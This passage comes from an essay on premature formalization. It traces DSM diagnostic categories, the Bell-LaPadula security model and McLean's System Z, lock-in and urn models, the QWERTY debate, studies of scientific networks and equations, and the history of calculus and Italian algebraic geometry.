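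The American Psychiatric Association adopted such criteria in 1980, in the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-III). Hempel influenced the manual indirectly, mostly through earlier research criteria. In the current edition, a diagnosis of major depression requires five of nine symptoms for at least two weeks, including either low mood or loss of interest. The person must also be in significant distress or have trouble functioning, and doctors must rule out some other causes.

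Researchers usually measure agreement between clinicians with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians each find depression in half their patients, they will agree half the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. When Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss reviewed older studies in 1974, they found an average kappa of 0.57 for schizophrenia and only 0.26 for neurotic depression. In an early trial of DSM-III, which Spitzer led, kappa for the main classes of disorder was 0.78 when two clinicians attended the same interview and 0.66 when they interviewed the patient separately.

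The gain was real, but these figures overstate it. Clinicians agree more when they hear the same answers, and those in the trials knew that someone was testing their agreement. In the DSM-5 field trials, published in 2013, two clinicians saw each patient separately under more ordinary conditions. Kappa was 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.28 for major depression.

The criteria left out causes because psychiatrists disagreed about them and needed definitions they could all use. Hyman (2010), in *The diagnosis of mental disorders*, argues that the focus on agreement came when the science was too immature to yield valid definitions of diseases. Steven Hyman had directed the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main American funder of research in the field. He objects to reification, which Nieweg (2005), in *On reification and natural kinds in psychiatry*, defines as mistaking artificial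 categories for kinds that exist in nature. In the terms used here, this is substitution, because researchers looked for the biology of "major depression" as the manual defined it without knowing whether it was a single condition.

There were reasons to doubt the manual's categories. At least 227 combinations of symptoms meet its current criteria for major depression, and two patients can both qualify with only one symptom in common. Many people who meet the criteria for one disorder also meet those for another. The genetic influences on schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which the manual lists in separate chapters, overlap heavily, with a correlation of about 0.7.

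The DSM categories have dominated for more than four decades. American insurers pay for treatment according to diagnoses, drug companies test new drugs on people with a particular diagnosis, and scientists long needed DSM categories to win grants. Hyman calls the situation a "cognitive prison" in the title of a later essay, *Psychiatric diagnosis*.

Defenders can point out that Spitzer's group never claimed to have found natural kinds. They wrote in the introduction to DSM-III that they did not assume sharp boundaries between disorders, or between a disorder and normality. Clinicians also needed a common language. Doctors can learn little from an antidepressant trial if they can't identify similar patients, and they couldn't reasonably wait for neuroscientists to discover what depression is. These arguments strongly support using the checklists to choose treatments, but offer much weaker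 support for using them to organize the search for causes.

In 2009 NIMH began the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), an alternative to DSM categories for research. Scientists using it study functions such as working memory and responses to threat or reward, from genes and brain circuits up to behavior, and include people with different diagnoses or none. In 2013 NIMH's director, Thomas Insel, announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories. Critics replied that RDoC favored biology before anyone knew whether biology would give the best classification. RDoC remains a research framework, and doctors can't use it to diagnose patients.

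In 2017, a group of researchers proposed the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which is based on statistics about which symptoms occur together. Depression and generalized anxiety, for instance, belong to a broad "internalizing" dimension on which everyone has a score. The group has developed questionnaires and begun to test them in clinics. But HiTOP also leaves causes largely unexplained, and a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug still needs a cutoff on the scale.

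Neither system has replaced the DSM in ordinary practice. The World Health Organization has gone further for personality disorders, replacing most of the old types in its current classification with a severity rating and a description of traits. Elsewhere the old categories survive partly because nobody has shown that another set works better for patients. That makes it hard to say how long they have delayed progress. If psychiatrists in 1980 couldn't have found the true causes under any scheme, the categories may have caused little delay before genetic and imaging studies became practical.

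### A definition of computer security

In the 1960s, computers began to serve many users at once, and the U.S. military wanted to keep secret files on machines that people without clearance could also use. MacKenzie and Pottinger report in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997) that "tiger teams" broke into such systems every time they tried, even after expensive repairs. A 1972 panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost the Air Force $100 million a year. Roger Schell, the Air Force officer behind the panel, wanted a mathematical definition of security so that evaluators could prove a system safe without imagining every attack.

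Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, supplied the first version. They described a computer as a series of states. Each state records which users or programs have which files open, who has permission to open what, and the security level of every user and file. In the developed model, a state is secure if it meets three conditions:

- Nobody is reading a file above their own level ("no read up").
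- No program that is reading a file can write to another file at a lower level ("no write down").
- The table of permissions allows every current access.

Human clerks could usually be trusted not to copy secrets into public files, but programs could not. The second condition therefore guards against Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly leaking data.

Bell and LaPadula also stated a result they called the Basic Security Theorem, which says that a system is always secure if it starts in a secure state and every change from a secure state leads to another. The theorem follows by induction, and it meant designers had to check only one change at a time. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a system core that followed such a model precisely would be "penetration-proof". Students still study the theorem in courses such as UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of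 Computer and Information Security* (2026).

In June 1986 John McLean of the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory presented a counterexample, System Z, in an online forum. Suppose a user without clearance asks to read a top-secret file. System Z lowers every user and every file to the lowest level, adds the necessary permission to the table, and opens the file. In the new state, a user at the lowest level is reading a file at the lowest level, with permission. All three conditions hold, so the state counts as secure. Every other request works the same way, so the system meets the theorem's conditions for security even though anyone can read anything.

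The definition restricted each state but not how levels could change between states. The theorem didn't independently support the definition either. McLean had already shown in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* that one can prove the same theorem for obviously insecure definitions. If we define a state as secure when people read only files *above* their level, a system that starts in such a state and preserves the property will also be "always secure".

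In *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean (1987) tried to repair the definition by restricting changes as well as states. For example, a system could not grant access and alter security levels in the same step. But McLean admitted that even the repaired version let a system lower a file's level whenever nobody was using the file, which could leak secrets. He suggested that there might be several related concepts of security for different applications, rather than a single one.

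In *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, Bell (1988) replied that McLean had misunderstood what a model is for. Newton's theory of the planets is no worse for leaving out nuclear forces, and Bell and LaPadula had chosen three aspects of security and never claimed to cover the rest. Anyone who wanted to exclude System Z could add a rule, known as tranquility, that security levels do not change. McLean had said that tranquility was not part of the model. Both were right, because Bell was citing the 1973 report and McLean a 1976 version that included a rule for changing levels.

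Bell also argued that mass downgrading can be legitimate. Soldiers carrying a computer near enemy lines may need to erase all its secrets before they are captured. The machine overwrites every file and then marks the empty files as unclassified, which in the model looks just like System Z. A blanket ban on such changes would rule out this machine.

This is a good defense of the model as a design tool, since designers could notice a suspicious rule and ask whether anyone wanted it. But the government also used the model to certify products. Its 1983 evaluation standard, known as the Orange Book, ranked systems from D to A1. From level B1 upward, systems had to enforce Bell-LaPadula-style rules, and for A1 a company had to prove that its design matched a formal model. McLean quoted the standard's claim that the "no write down" rule was enough to stop Trojan horses from compromising information.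 System Z shows that this is false. An evaluator who relied on the definition needed it to cover the rest of security, or at least needed to know what it left out.

System Z was an artificial example, and the model's practical gaps mattered more. A program that prints documents at every level has to read a top-secret file and later write to an unclassified queue, which the rules forbid, so designers exempted such "trusted" programs and had to verify each one separately. Programs could also leak information through "covert channels", which the model did not represent. For example, if the computer blocks changes to a file while another program is reading it, a top-secret program can send a message by opening and closing an unclassified file in a pattern. An uncleared program can decode the message by noting when its own attempts to write to the file fail. Bell and LaPadula knew about both problems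 by the mid-1970s.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) counts 76 evaluations under the standard from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products. Only 15 were at level B2 or above, and only four were at A1. The first A1 system sold fewer than 30 copies. The Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of a decade on another and canceled it in 1990 after a successful field test, because too few customers wanted it. By then most customers had moved from shared machines to individual workstations. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorized changes to data than about levels of secrecy. Even in a military experiment with a message system, the model made email almost unusable.

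The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the Orange Book in 1999. On January 1, 2000, the government withdrew the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), which included the Orange Book. According to Lipner, when independent researchers began looking for flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better under attack than unevaluated ones. Most of the evaluated products had passed only at lower levels, so this doesn't count strongly against the formal model itself.

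Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had proposed a different definition in 1982, called noninterference. Let w be the sequence of commands that all users give, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the commands of users who have access to secrets. The system is secure if an uncleared user sees the same thing in both cases:

view(w) = view(purge(w))

System Z fails this test, because an uncleared user can open a secret file and see what someone with clearance wrote in it. The trick with the locked file fails the test too, because whether the uncleared program can write depends on what the top-secret program does. The definition therefore covers many covert channels automatically.

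But noninterference is often too strict. If a cleared user sends an encrypted message over a public line, an eavesdropper sees a signal that would otherwise not be there, so the system fails the test even if nobody can break the encryption. Later researchers weakened the definition, and some found that two systems could each satisfy a version of it but violate it when connected. In 2013 a team in Australia proved a form of noninterference for the actual code of a small operating system core, seL4. The proof did not cover leaks through timing, but it provided something like the assurance that Schell had wanted forty years earlier.

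The Bell-LaPadula model probably did not cause all of that delay. In the early 1980s, experts using the available software could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day, so a better definition would not have produced many verified systems. But the official standard made things worse. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote Stephen Walker, who had led the Defense Department's work on computer security, complaining that the government made developers convert their proof software for one old system, Multics, while everyone else was moving to newer machines. He thought this had used up their energy without advancing the technology.

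### How each framework lost its hold

In each case, someone had stated the main gap long before the framework lost its hold, if it has lost it at all.

| Framework | When someone had stated the gap | When it lost its hold | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull's equations | 1930 | mid-1950s to 1960s | Smaller models and cognitive psychology |
| Economic models without increasing returns | 1943 or earlier | late 1970s to 1989 | Models with increasing returns |
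| DSM categories | 1980 | Still in use | Nothing yet in most clinics |
| Bell-LaPadula as an official standard | mid-1970s | 1990s | Broader standards and ordinary commercial systems |

After Hull died, his theory lost its reputation, and younger psychologists moved on to other work. They could do so easily because no law or contract required anyone to use his equations. Economists who rejected formal models had much less success. The change in economics came from people who accepted the profession's standards and showed that models with increasing returns could meet them. In computer security, McLean's proof persuaded many specialists, but customers did more than logicians to end the use of the Orange Book. A former director of NIMH strongly criticized the DSM, and the institute no longer supports it exclusively in research, but clinics and insurers still use it.

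Not all the years between the two dates in the table were lost. Hull's critics were publishing throughout the time he was dominant, and psychiatrists may have had no better classification to adopt. Computer security needed better proof software as well as a better definition. Economics is the strongest of the four cases for decades of avoidable loss, because the missing model used only simple algebra and the idea it expressed had been in print since 1943.

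## Why a poor formalization can persist

Researchers may keep using a framework with known faults without being stubborn. Economists and philosophers have built models in which sensible people settle on the worse of two options and stay with it. Other researchers have measured how equations and famous scientists affect what people admire, cite and publish. Little of this work studied formalization directly, so how far it applies depends on whether the same conditions hold.

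### Substitution and lock-in

Sometimes a poor formalization persists because nobody notices its faults. This can happen through substitution, in which researchers study the formal definition in place of the concept and stop checking that the two still match. Suppose a definition fits all the familiar examples, so researchers prove theorems about it and apply them to new kinds of case. If the definition has a 95% chance of fitting each new kind, independently of the others, the chance that it fits 14 new kinds is 0.95^14, or about 49%.

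Proving more theorems won't reveal a mismatch between a definition and the concept it is meant to capture, because the theorems are true of the definition whether or not it fits. Bell and LaPadula's theorem, for instance, held for System Z. To find the fault, someone has to take a new example, judge informally whether the concept applies, and check whether the definition gives the same result. That requires people who still have the informal concept and trust it enough to question the definition when the two disagree.

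Lock-in is a different problem, because here people know the faults and stay anyway. Suppose everyone in a field uses formalism A, and a better one, B, appears. Let g be what each researcher gains from B's better fit, and c the cost of learning it. Let s be the value of using the same formalism as everyone else, which makes it easier to build on colleagues' theorems, teach from existing textbooks and satisfy referees. Anyone who switches alone loses s, so switching pays only if g is greater than c + s. If all of them switch together, they keep s, and they gain as long as g is greater than c. The field is therefore in a trap whenever

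c < g < c + s

If g is 3, c is 2 and s is 4, a researcher who switches alone loses 3, but if everyone switches, each gains 1. Krugman's factories were in the same position. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* uses game theory to describe the same problem with technologies. In its terms, staying with A is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing alone, but it is inefficient, because everyone would be better off if they all switched.

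If g is less than c, the field should stay with A even though everybody agrees that B is better. Both situations are lock-in, but only the trap is wasteful. They look the same from the outside, so people who agree on a framework's history can still disagree about whether it did harm.

### Copying earlier choices

The trap explains why a field might stay with A, but not why it chose A first. Chance may be enough to explain that choice. In a simple model, two formalisms are equally good, and an urn starts with one ball for each. Every newcomer draws a ball at random, adopts that formalism, and returns the ball with another of the same kind, in effect copying a random earlier choice.

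If the first three newcomers adopt A, the urn holds four A balls and one B ball, so the next newcomer adopts A with probability 4/5. The first three newcomers will all choose the same formalism half the time.

*Non-Linear Urn Processes* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987) explains that the shares in an urn like this eventually settle, but at a random level. A is as likely to end up with 0–10% of the field as with 45–55%. Early luck also lasts. If the first three newcomers adopt A, the chance that A ends up with less than half the field is only (1/2)^4, or 1/16.

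Still, B keeps some share of the field. For one formalism to take over completely, newcomers have to favor the leader more than in proportion to its numbers. Suppose each formalism's attraction is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After three adoptions of A, the next newcomer chooses A with probability 16/17, and the chance that no later newcomer chooses B is about 76%. Under proportional copying, that chance is zero. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) gives the general condition. If an option with k adopters has attraction k^β, all newcomers from some point on choose the same option if and only if β is greater than 1.

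The economist W. Brian Arthur had already given a reason why the leader's attraction might be that strong. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents a model in which half the newcomers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose people value their favorite at 4 units more than the other option, and each earlier adopter adds 1 unit to the value of the option they chose. Until one option is five adopters ahead, everyone takes their favorite, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each newcomer. After that, even people who would have preferred the other option join the leader, and its lead keeps growing. On average, it takes 25 newcomers to reach this point.

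Everyone in this model is rational and knows what each option is currently worth. Yet nobody can predict which option will win, the winner may be worse in the long run, and a small subsidy for the loser no longer has any effect. Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that expectations can make lock-in more likely. For example, graduate students may learn whichever formalism they expect journal editors to want in ten years.

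These models fit formalization well in some ways. The newcomers who draw from the urn don't judge the options on merit, and people choosing between premature formalizations can't reliably do so either. Formalisms also improve with use, as people add theorems, software and textbooks. But the outcome depends on how strongly newcomers favor the leader, and Gottfried and Grosskinsky say this can barely be measured in real systems. Researchers can also learn two formalisms and translate between them, as physicists do with the wave and matrix versions of quantum mechanics.

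### The QWERTY dispute

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington took over its manufacture in 1873. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam and came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row had ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

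David's explanation starts with touch typing, which people developed in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had, so the system became cheaper to use as QWERTY spread. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so the manufacturers adapted. Science has close counterparts to these conditions. Theorems depend on particular definitions, a bigger field supports more textbooks and journals, and researchers cannot get back the years they spent learning a framework.

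David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". The main evidence that it was wrong came from U.S. Navy experiments in the 1940s, which retrained typists on the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in 1932. The typists' extra speed paid for the retraining within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They don't deny that the past matters. *Typing Errors* (1996), the version of their argument in Reason magazine, accepts that some choices last, but distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that people are stuck with choices that no longer make sense.

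Kay (2011) defends David in *Separating Myth from Probability*, pointing out that the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite had found Dvorak's keyboard 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. That advantage is real but may be too small to matter. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours. A typist who becomes 5% faster needs about 2,000 hours of typing, or roughly a year of full-time work, to make up the lost time. An employer might reasonably decide not to pay for the retraining, especially since the typist could then take the skill to another office. On these figures, QWERTY may have been a slightly worse keyboard that wasn't worth replacing, rather than a trap.

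Other evidence also suggests that traps are rare, at least in markets. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets in 2009 and never found participants staying with an inferior product. They concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace". However, laboratory participants have not spent ten years training on one of the products. The argument about the keyboard continues, and Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for fixing two misconceptions in many people's minds. David was fairly cautious in 1985, calling the story illustrative and leaving open how much of the world works this way.

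Liebowitz and Margolis set a useful standard for claims about formalization too. Anyone who says a field is in a trap should be able to name a better alternative and show that it would be worth the effort of switching. The claim probably meets this standard for development economics but may not for psychiatry.

But a research field seems less likely than a market to escape such a trap. A company that owns a better product can sell it cheaply at first, or even pay people to switch, and recover the money later. Nobody owns a definition, so nobody can profit from paying a whole field to change. The gain from switching is also harder to demonstrate. Anyone can time two typists, but researchers who can't yet tell whether a definition captures a concept can hardly tell how much better a rival would be.

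### When everyone hears the same bad news

Unlike Arthur's adopters, who know what each option is worth when they choose it, scientists usually have to find out by trying. If too many of them give up on a good idea at the same time, they may never learn that it was good. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this possibility with a model that two economists had proposed. In it, scientists choose between an old theory, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist works with whichever theory looks more promising, then uses Bayes' theorem to learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

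Suppose the old theory succeeds in half of all experiments, and the new one succeeds in either 60% or 40%. The new theory's true rate is 60%. A scientist who thinks there is a 60% chance that the new theory is better tries it ten times, and it succeeds only four times. (The chance of a result this bad or worse is about one in six.) By Bayes' theorem, the scientist's confidence in the new theory falls to 40%, so the scientist goes back to the old one. Colleagues who hear only this result will do the same if their confidence began below about 69%. Experiments with the old theory provide no evidence about the new one, so if everyone abandons the new theory, nobody will produce the results that could correct the mistake.

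*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) reports computer simulations in which a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, although communities that share everything settle faster. Full sharing exposes everyone at once to an unlucky run of early results. When scientists hear from only a few colleagues, some will miss those results and keep testing, and what they find later can persuade the rest.

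In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) tested how widely this holds by running similar simulations with different settings. They found that the benefit appears only when the community is small, scientists run few experiments at a time and the two theories are almost equally good. Otherwise, scientists who share everything usually reach the right answer, and do so sooner. In a 2016 preprint of the paper, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". In a small example of sharpening, they could show where the effect disappears because Zollman had stated the model exactly.

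The theories in these simulations need not be formal, so the results don't show that formal theories are especially likely to win by mistake. The simulations also assume that each experiment clearly succeeds or fails, and people using a premature formalization often lack such clear results. But a new field that is trying to define its concepts may well be small and have little evidence, and these are roughly the conditions in which the effect appears. It might then help if a few people kept working informally or on a rival definition after most of their colleagues had lost interest. They could do this without hiding any results, so the criticism of Zollman's effect doesn't count against this approach.

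### How equations affect readers

The scientists in these models weigh evidence correctly, and go wrong only because of bad luck and who communicates with whom. In an overview of research on such networks, Zollman (2025) contrasts this kind of explanation with those based on social psychology. One psychological possibility is that people think better of research when it looks mathematical.

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that colleagues there were too much in awe of mathematics. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this on 200 American adults recruited online, all with a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among the Meriam people of Australia and one about how a criminal record affects job applicants. For each person, one of the two abstracts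 ended with an added sentence containing an equation and the claim that a mathematical model had been developed "to describe sequential effects". The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. On average, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher than the other, but the difference depended on what people had studied.

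| Area of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Experience reading research didn't protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Mathematical training may have protected people, but Eriksson notes that the experiment did not test this, since people with science degrees differ from others in many ways. The medical group was too small to support a firm conclusion.

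This is evidence about first impressions. Participants received 50 cents for about five minutes' work and were not deciding whether to publish a paper or base their own research on it. The equation also didn't formalize anything. But if a meaningless equation can raise a paper's reputation, a formula that merely fits its concept badly probably can too, at least among readers who can't check it. Those readers may include the people who know the informal concept best, so their respect could remove one of the main safeguards against substitution.

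Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, compared how often biology papers were cited with how many equations they contained. Each additional equation per page of main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. If that rate holds throughout, a paper with three more equations per page would receive about 37% as many citations. The drop was in citations from nontheoretical papers, while theorists tended to cite long papers with many equations more often.

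Equations in an appendix made no difference to citations. Fawcett and Higginson said in the University of Bristol's *Scientists struggle with mathematical details* that the best solution was to explain the mathematics at greater length, but that moving some of it to an appendix might be the most practical. The study was observational, and papers with more equations may also have narrower subjects, which would reduce their citations even if every biologist read mathematics easily.

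The two studies are compatible, because people can admire a paper without using it. Hull's 1940 book may be an example. But the studies suggest different outcomes for a poor formalization. It may keep its reputation and attract funding and students if outsiders are impressed and don't look closely, but it is more likely to become an idle formalism if they ignore it. The effect on citations could still encourage substitution among its few users, since theorists who mostly read and cite one another hear less from the people whose experiments would show that a definition no longer fits.

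### After a leading scientist dies

Respect for a person can also protect a framework. Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs less because its opponents are convinced than because they eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim by studying what happened to the fields of eminent life scientists who died early. The timing of an early death is usually unrelated to the state of the field, so changes afterward are more likely to result from the scientist's absence.

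After a field's leader died, the leader's collaborators published fewer papers in the field, and outsiders who had never worked with the leader published more. In an earlier working paper by Azoulay and colleagues, which covered 452 scientists, the outsiders' increase averaged 8.6%. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Before the death, they had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader.

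The leader's absence did not always bring in outsiders, who entered only the fields that were less hostile to outside ideas. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in the working paper that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". That seems fair, because the effect was moderate. An increase of 8.6% does not suggest that the leaders had been keeping out many rivals, and highly cited work is not always better.

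Of these studies, this one has the best evidence about real scientists but probably the weakest connection with formalization. Most of the life sciences do not depend on a single set of axioms or definitions, and the researchers counted who published and what they cited, not which concepts they used. A formal framework might depend on its leader less than an informal one does, because students can learn it from a textbook and extend it without the founder's judgment. Hull's theory lasted about a decade after his death. If insurers or government buyers require a definition, as they did with the DSM and the Orange Book, it can outlast its authors' influence.

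## What happens in fields that formalize late

The frameworks of Hull, the psychiatrists and the computer security experts did some harm, but that is a reason to formalize later only if fields that wait do better. Mathematicians used calculus very successfully for about 150 years before they could define its basic ideas exactly. A school of Italian geometers also trusted their intuition, but other mathematicians eventually had to rebuild the field. Psychologists and consciousness researchers still disagree about whether they have waited too long.

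### Calculus before exact definitions

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus in the late seventeenth century. To find how fast x² grows, mathematicians increased x by a small amount h and calculated

((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

They then dropped the h, which left 2x. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that h cannot be nonzero when we divide by it and zero when we drop it. He was right, and Grabiner (1983) finds in *Who Gave You the Epsilon?* that no eighteenth-century mathematician fully answered him.

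Most of them carried on anyway. They worked out how strings vibrate and how planets move, and they took risks with infinite sums. Leonhard Euler, for instance, wanted to add up 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. He knew that if a polynomial in u has the constant term 1, the reciprocals of its roots add up to minus the coefficient of u. He applied this rule to an infinite series:

1 − u/6 + u²/120 − ...

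If u = x², this series equals (sin x)/x, which is zero when u is π², 4π², 9π² and so on. The reciprocals of these numbers must then add up to 1/6, so Euler's sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. Nobody had shown that infinite series obey the rules for polynomials, and in general they don't. But anyone could add up enough terms to see that the total approaches 1.645.

Grabiner thinks eighteenth-century mathematicians were usually right because they mostly studied well-behaved functions, many of which came from physics, and because the best of them understood the subject deeply enough to avoid the pitfalls.

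### What Cauchy and Weierstrass added

Mathematicians became more interested in foundations toward 1800. Some felt that the old methods had reached their limit, and more mathematicians had to teach for a living, which forced them to explain the basic concepts. The interest did not arise because their results kept failing. In 1784, Joseph-Louis Lagrange and his colleagues at the Berlin Academy offered a prize for a solution to the problem of foundations.

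Lagrange's own solution was a premature formalization. He defined the derivative as the coefficient of h in the expansion of f(x + h) in powers of h, and he assumed that such a series determines the function. In 1822 Augustin-Louis Cauchy showed that it does not, since the function e^(−1/x²), with the value 0 at x = 0, has the same series there as the function that is 0 everywhere. But Lagrange had also used inequalities to prove many results about derivatives, and Cauchy could keep most of those proofs after replacing the definition.

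In modern terms, Cauchy's definition makes L the derivative if, for every positive number ε, there is a positive number δ such that the ratio is within ε of L whenever h is nonzero and smaller than δ in size. For x², the ratio differs from 2x by h, so we can choose δ = ε. This answers Berkeley's objection because h is never zero and never dropped.

The techniques Cauchy used to make calculus rigorous came from its informal period. Earlier mathematicians had calculated how large an error remained after a given number of terms in a series. Cauchy instead asked how many terms would keep the error below a given size. Grabiner connects Cauchy's ε with the French word *erreur*. A mathematician who tried to answer Berkeley in 1734 would have lacked much of this material, so waiting had an advantage.

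Cauchy's version still had a gap. In 1821 he stated that if a series of continuous functions has a sum at every point, the sum is continuous too. By then Joseph Fourier's work on heat had made series of sines important, and in 1826 Niels Abel pointed out an exception:

sin x − (1/2) sin 2x + (1/3) sin 3x − ...

In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous. The series sin x − (1/2) sin 2x + (1/3) sin 3x − ... is a counterexample. Between −π and π it adds up to x/2, but at π every term is 0, so the sum drops suddenly from almost π/2 to 0. The closer x is to π, the more terms we need for the same accuracy. Cauchy had not distinguished between a number of terms that works for every x at once and one that depends on x. Karl Weierstrass and others drew this distinction in the following decades, and Cauchy's theorem holds in the first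 case. In 1872 Weierstrass also published a continuous function that has no derivative anywhere. Intuition had worked well for functions from physics but was a poor guide to functions like these.

*Who Gave you the Cauchy-Weierstrass Tale?*, a 2011 history of the period, argues against interpreting Cauchy through Weierstrass's later work, since Cauchy also reasoned with infinitely small numbers. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson developed a rigorous theory of such numbers, so Weierstrass's approach was not the only possible answer to Berkeley. Mathematicians may have lost something by abandoning the older idea for a century, though physicists and engineers kept using it informally.

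### The Italian geometers

An algebraic surface is the set of points that satisfy a polynomial equation. A sphere, for example, is the set of points that satisfy x² + y² + z² = 1. In the decades around 1900, Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques sorted these surfaces into broad families, and later mathematicians largely confirmed their classification.

De Toffoli and Fontanari (2022), in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*, quote Castelnuovo's account of how he and Enriques studied surfaces. They collected examples and sorted them into two groups. Surfaces in one group behaved much like curves, which mathematicians already understood, while those in the other broke the expected rules. They guessed at properties that all the surfaces might share, tested each guess on new examples, and looked for a proof if the guess survived. When Castelnuovo relied on an unproved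 principle, he said so in print.

Enriques felt less need for proof. Once, after he and his student Fabio Conforto had tried in vain to prove a statement, Conforto told him he could not see why it was true. Enriques pointed his walking stick at a little dog on a windowsill and said that this was like Conforto saying he couldn't see the dog.

Enriques was often right. In 1904 he and Francesco Severi each published a proof of a central theorem about how curves on a surface can vary. According to *The Picard scheme*, Severi noticed in 1921 that both proofs had serious gaps. But the theorem was true, and Henri Poincaré had by then proved it by other methods. Enriques tried again in 1936 with an argument about infinitely close curves and called it fully rigorous. Mumford (2011), in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, concludes that Enriques had the right ideas but did not know how to define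 them precisely, and compares his level of rigor to Leibniz's.

Severi's later work did more damage. In 1946 he published a proof that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips, but the true maximum is 65. In 1934 he had claimed, roughly, that a finite number of parameters is always enough to classify sets of points on a surface up to a certain kind of equivalence. Mumford proved in 1968 that for many surfaces no finite number is enough. Some of Severi's faulty proofs had true conclusions. *Complex surfaces of general type* describes how later mathematicians found a false assumption in his 1932 proof of an inequality and restated the result as a conjecture, which Rita Pardini proved in 2005.

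In a 1994 email, Mumford wrote that Severi had published "books full of garbage" and that outsiders no longer knew what anyone had proved. Such uncertainty carries over into later work. If one in 50 published theorems is false and a new paper relies on 20 published theorems, chosen independently, the chance that all 20 are true is about 67%. In the 1940s and 1950s, Oscar Zariski and André Weil rebuilt algebraic geometry on exact algebraic definitions.

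The decline had causes besides lack of rigor. Mumford also blamed Severi's dictatorial temperament, and Italy's racial laws of 1938 drove Enriques from his post. *Francesco Severi* (2018) describes Mumford as rather hard on Severi and quotes a mathematician who thought few later papers on the same subject would survive if errors were a reason to ignore them. Rigorous geometers make mistakes too. *Wolf Barth (1942–2016)* (2017) recounts how two of them claimed in the early 1980s that a degree-six surface could have at most 64 nodes. Barth found one with 65 in 1996, and others soon proved that no such surface has more.

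### Jaffe and Quinn against Thurston

In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn used the Italian school as a warning. Physicists such as Edward Witten had begun to make striking mathematical claims without proofs, and some mathematicians wanted to do the same. Jaffe and Quinn argued that proofs catch errors in mathematicians' speculations, as experiments do in physicists'. They welcomed speculation as long as authors labeled it, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem", and left a major share of the credit to whoever found the proof. Otherwise, they feared, nobody would bother to fill the gaps, because completing someone else's "theorem" earns little credit.

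Jaffe and Quinn also wrote that casual reasoning had caused "a plague of problems" in eighteenth-century calculus. Grabiner's history is more convincing, because she explains why errors were rare and why most of the trouble came later, with series like Fourier's.

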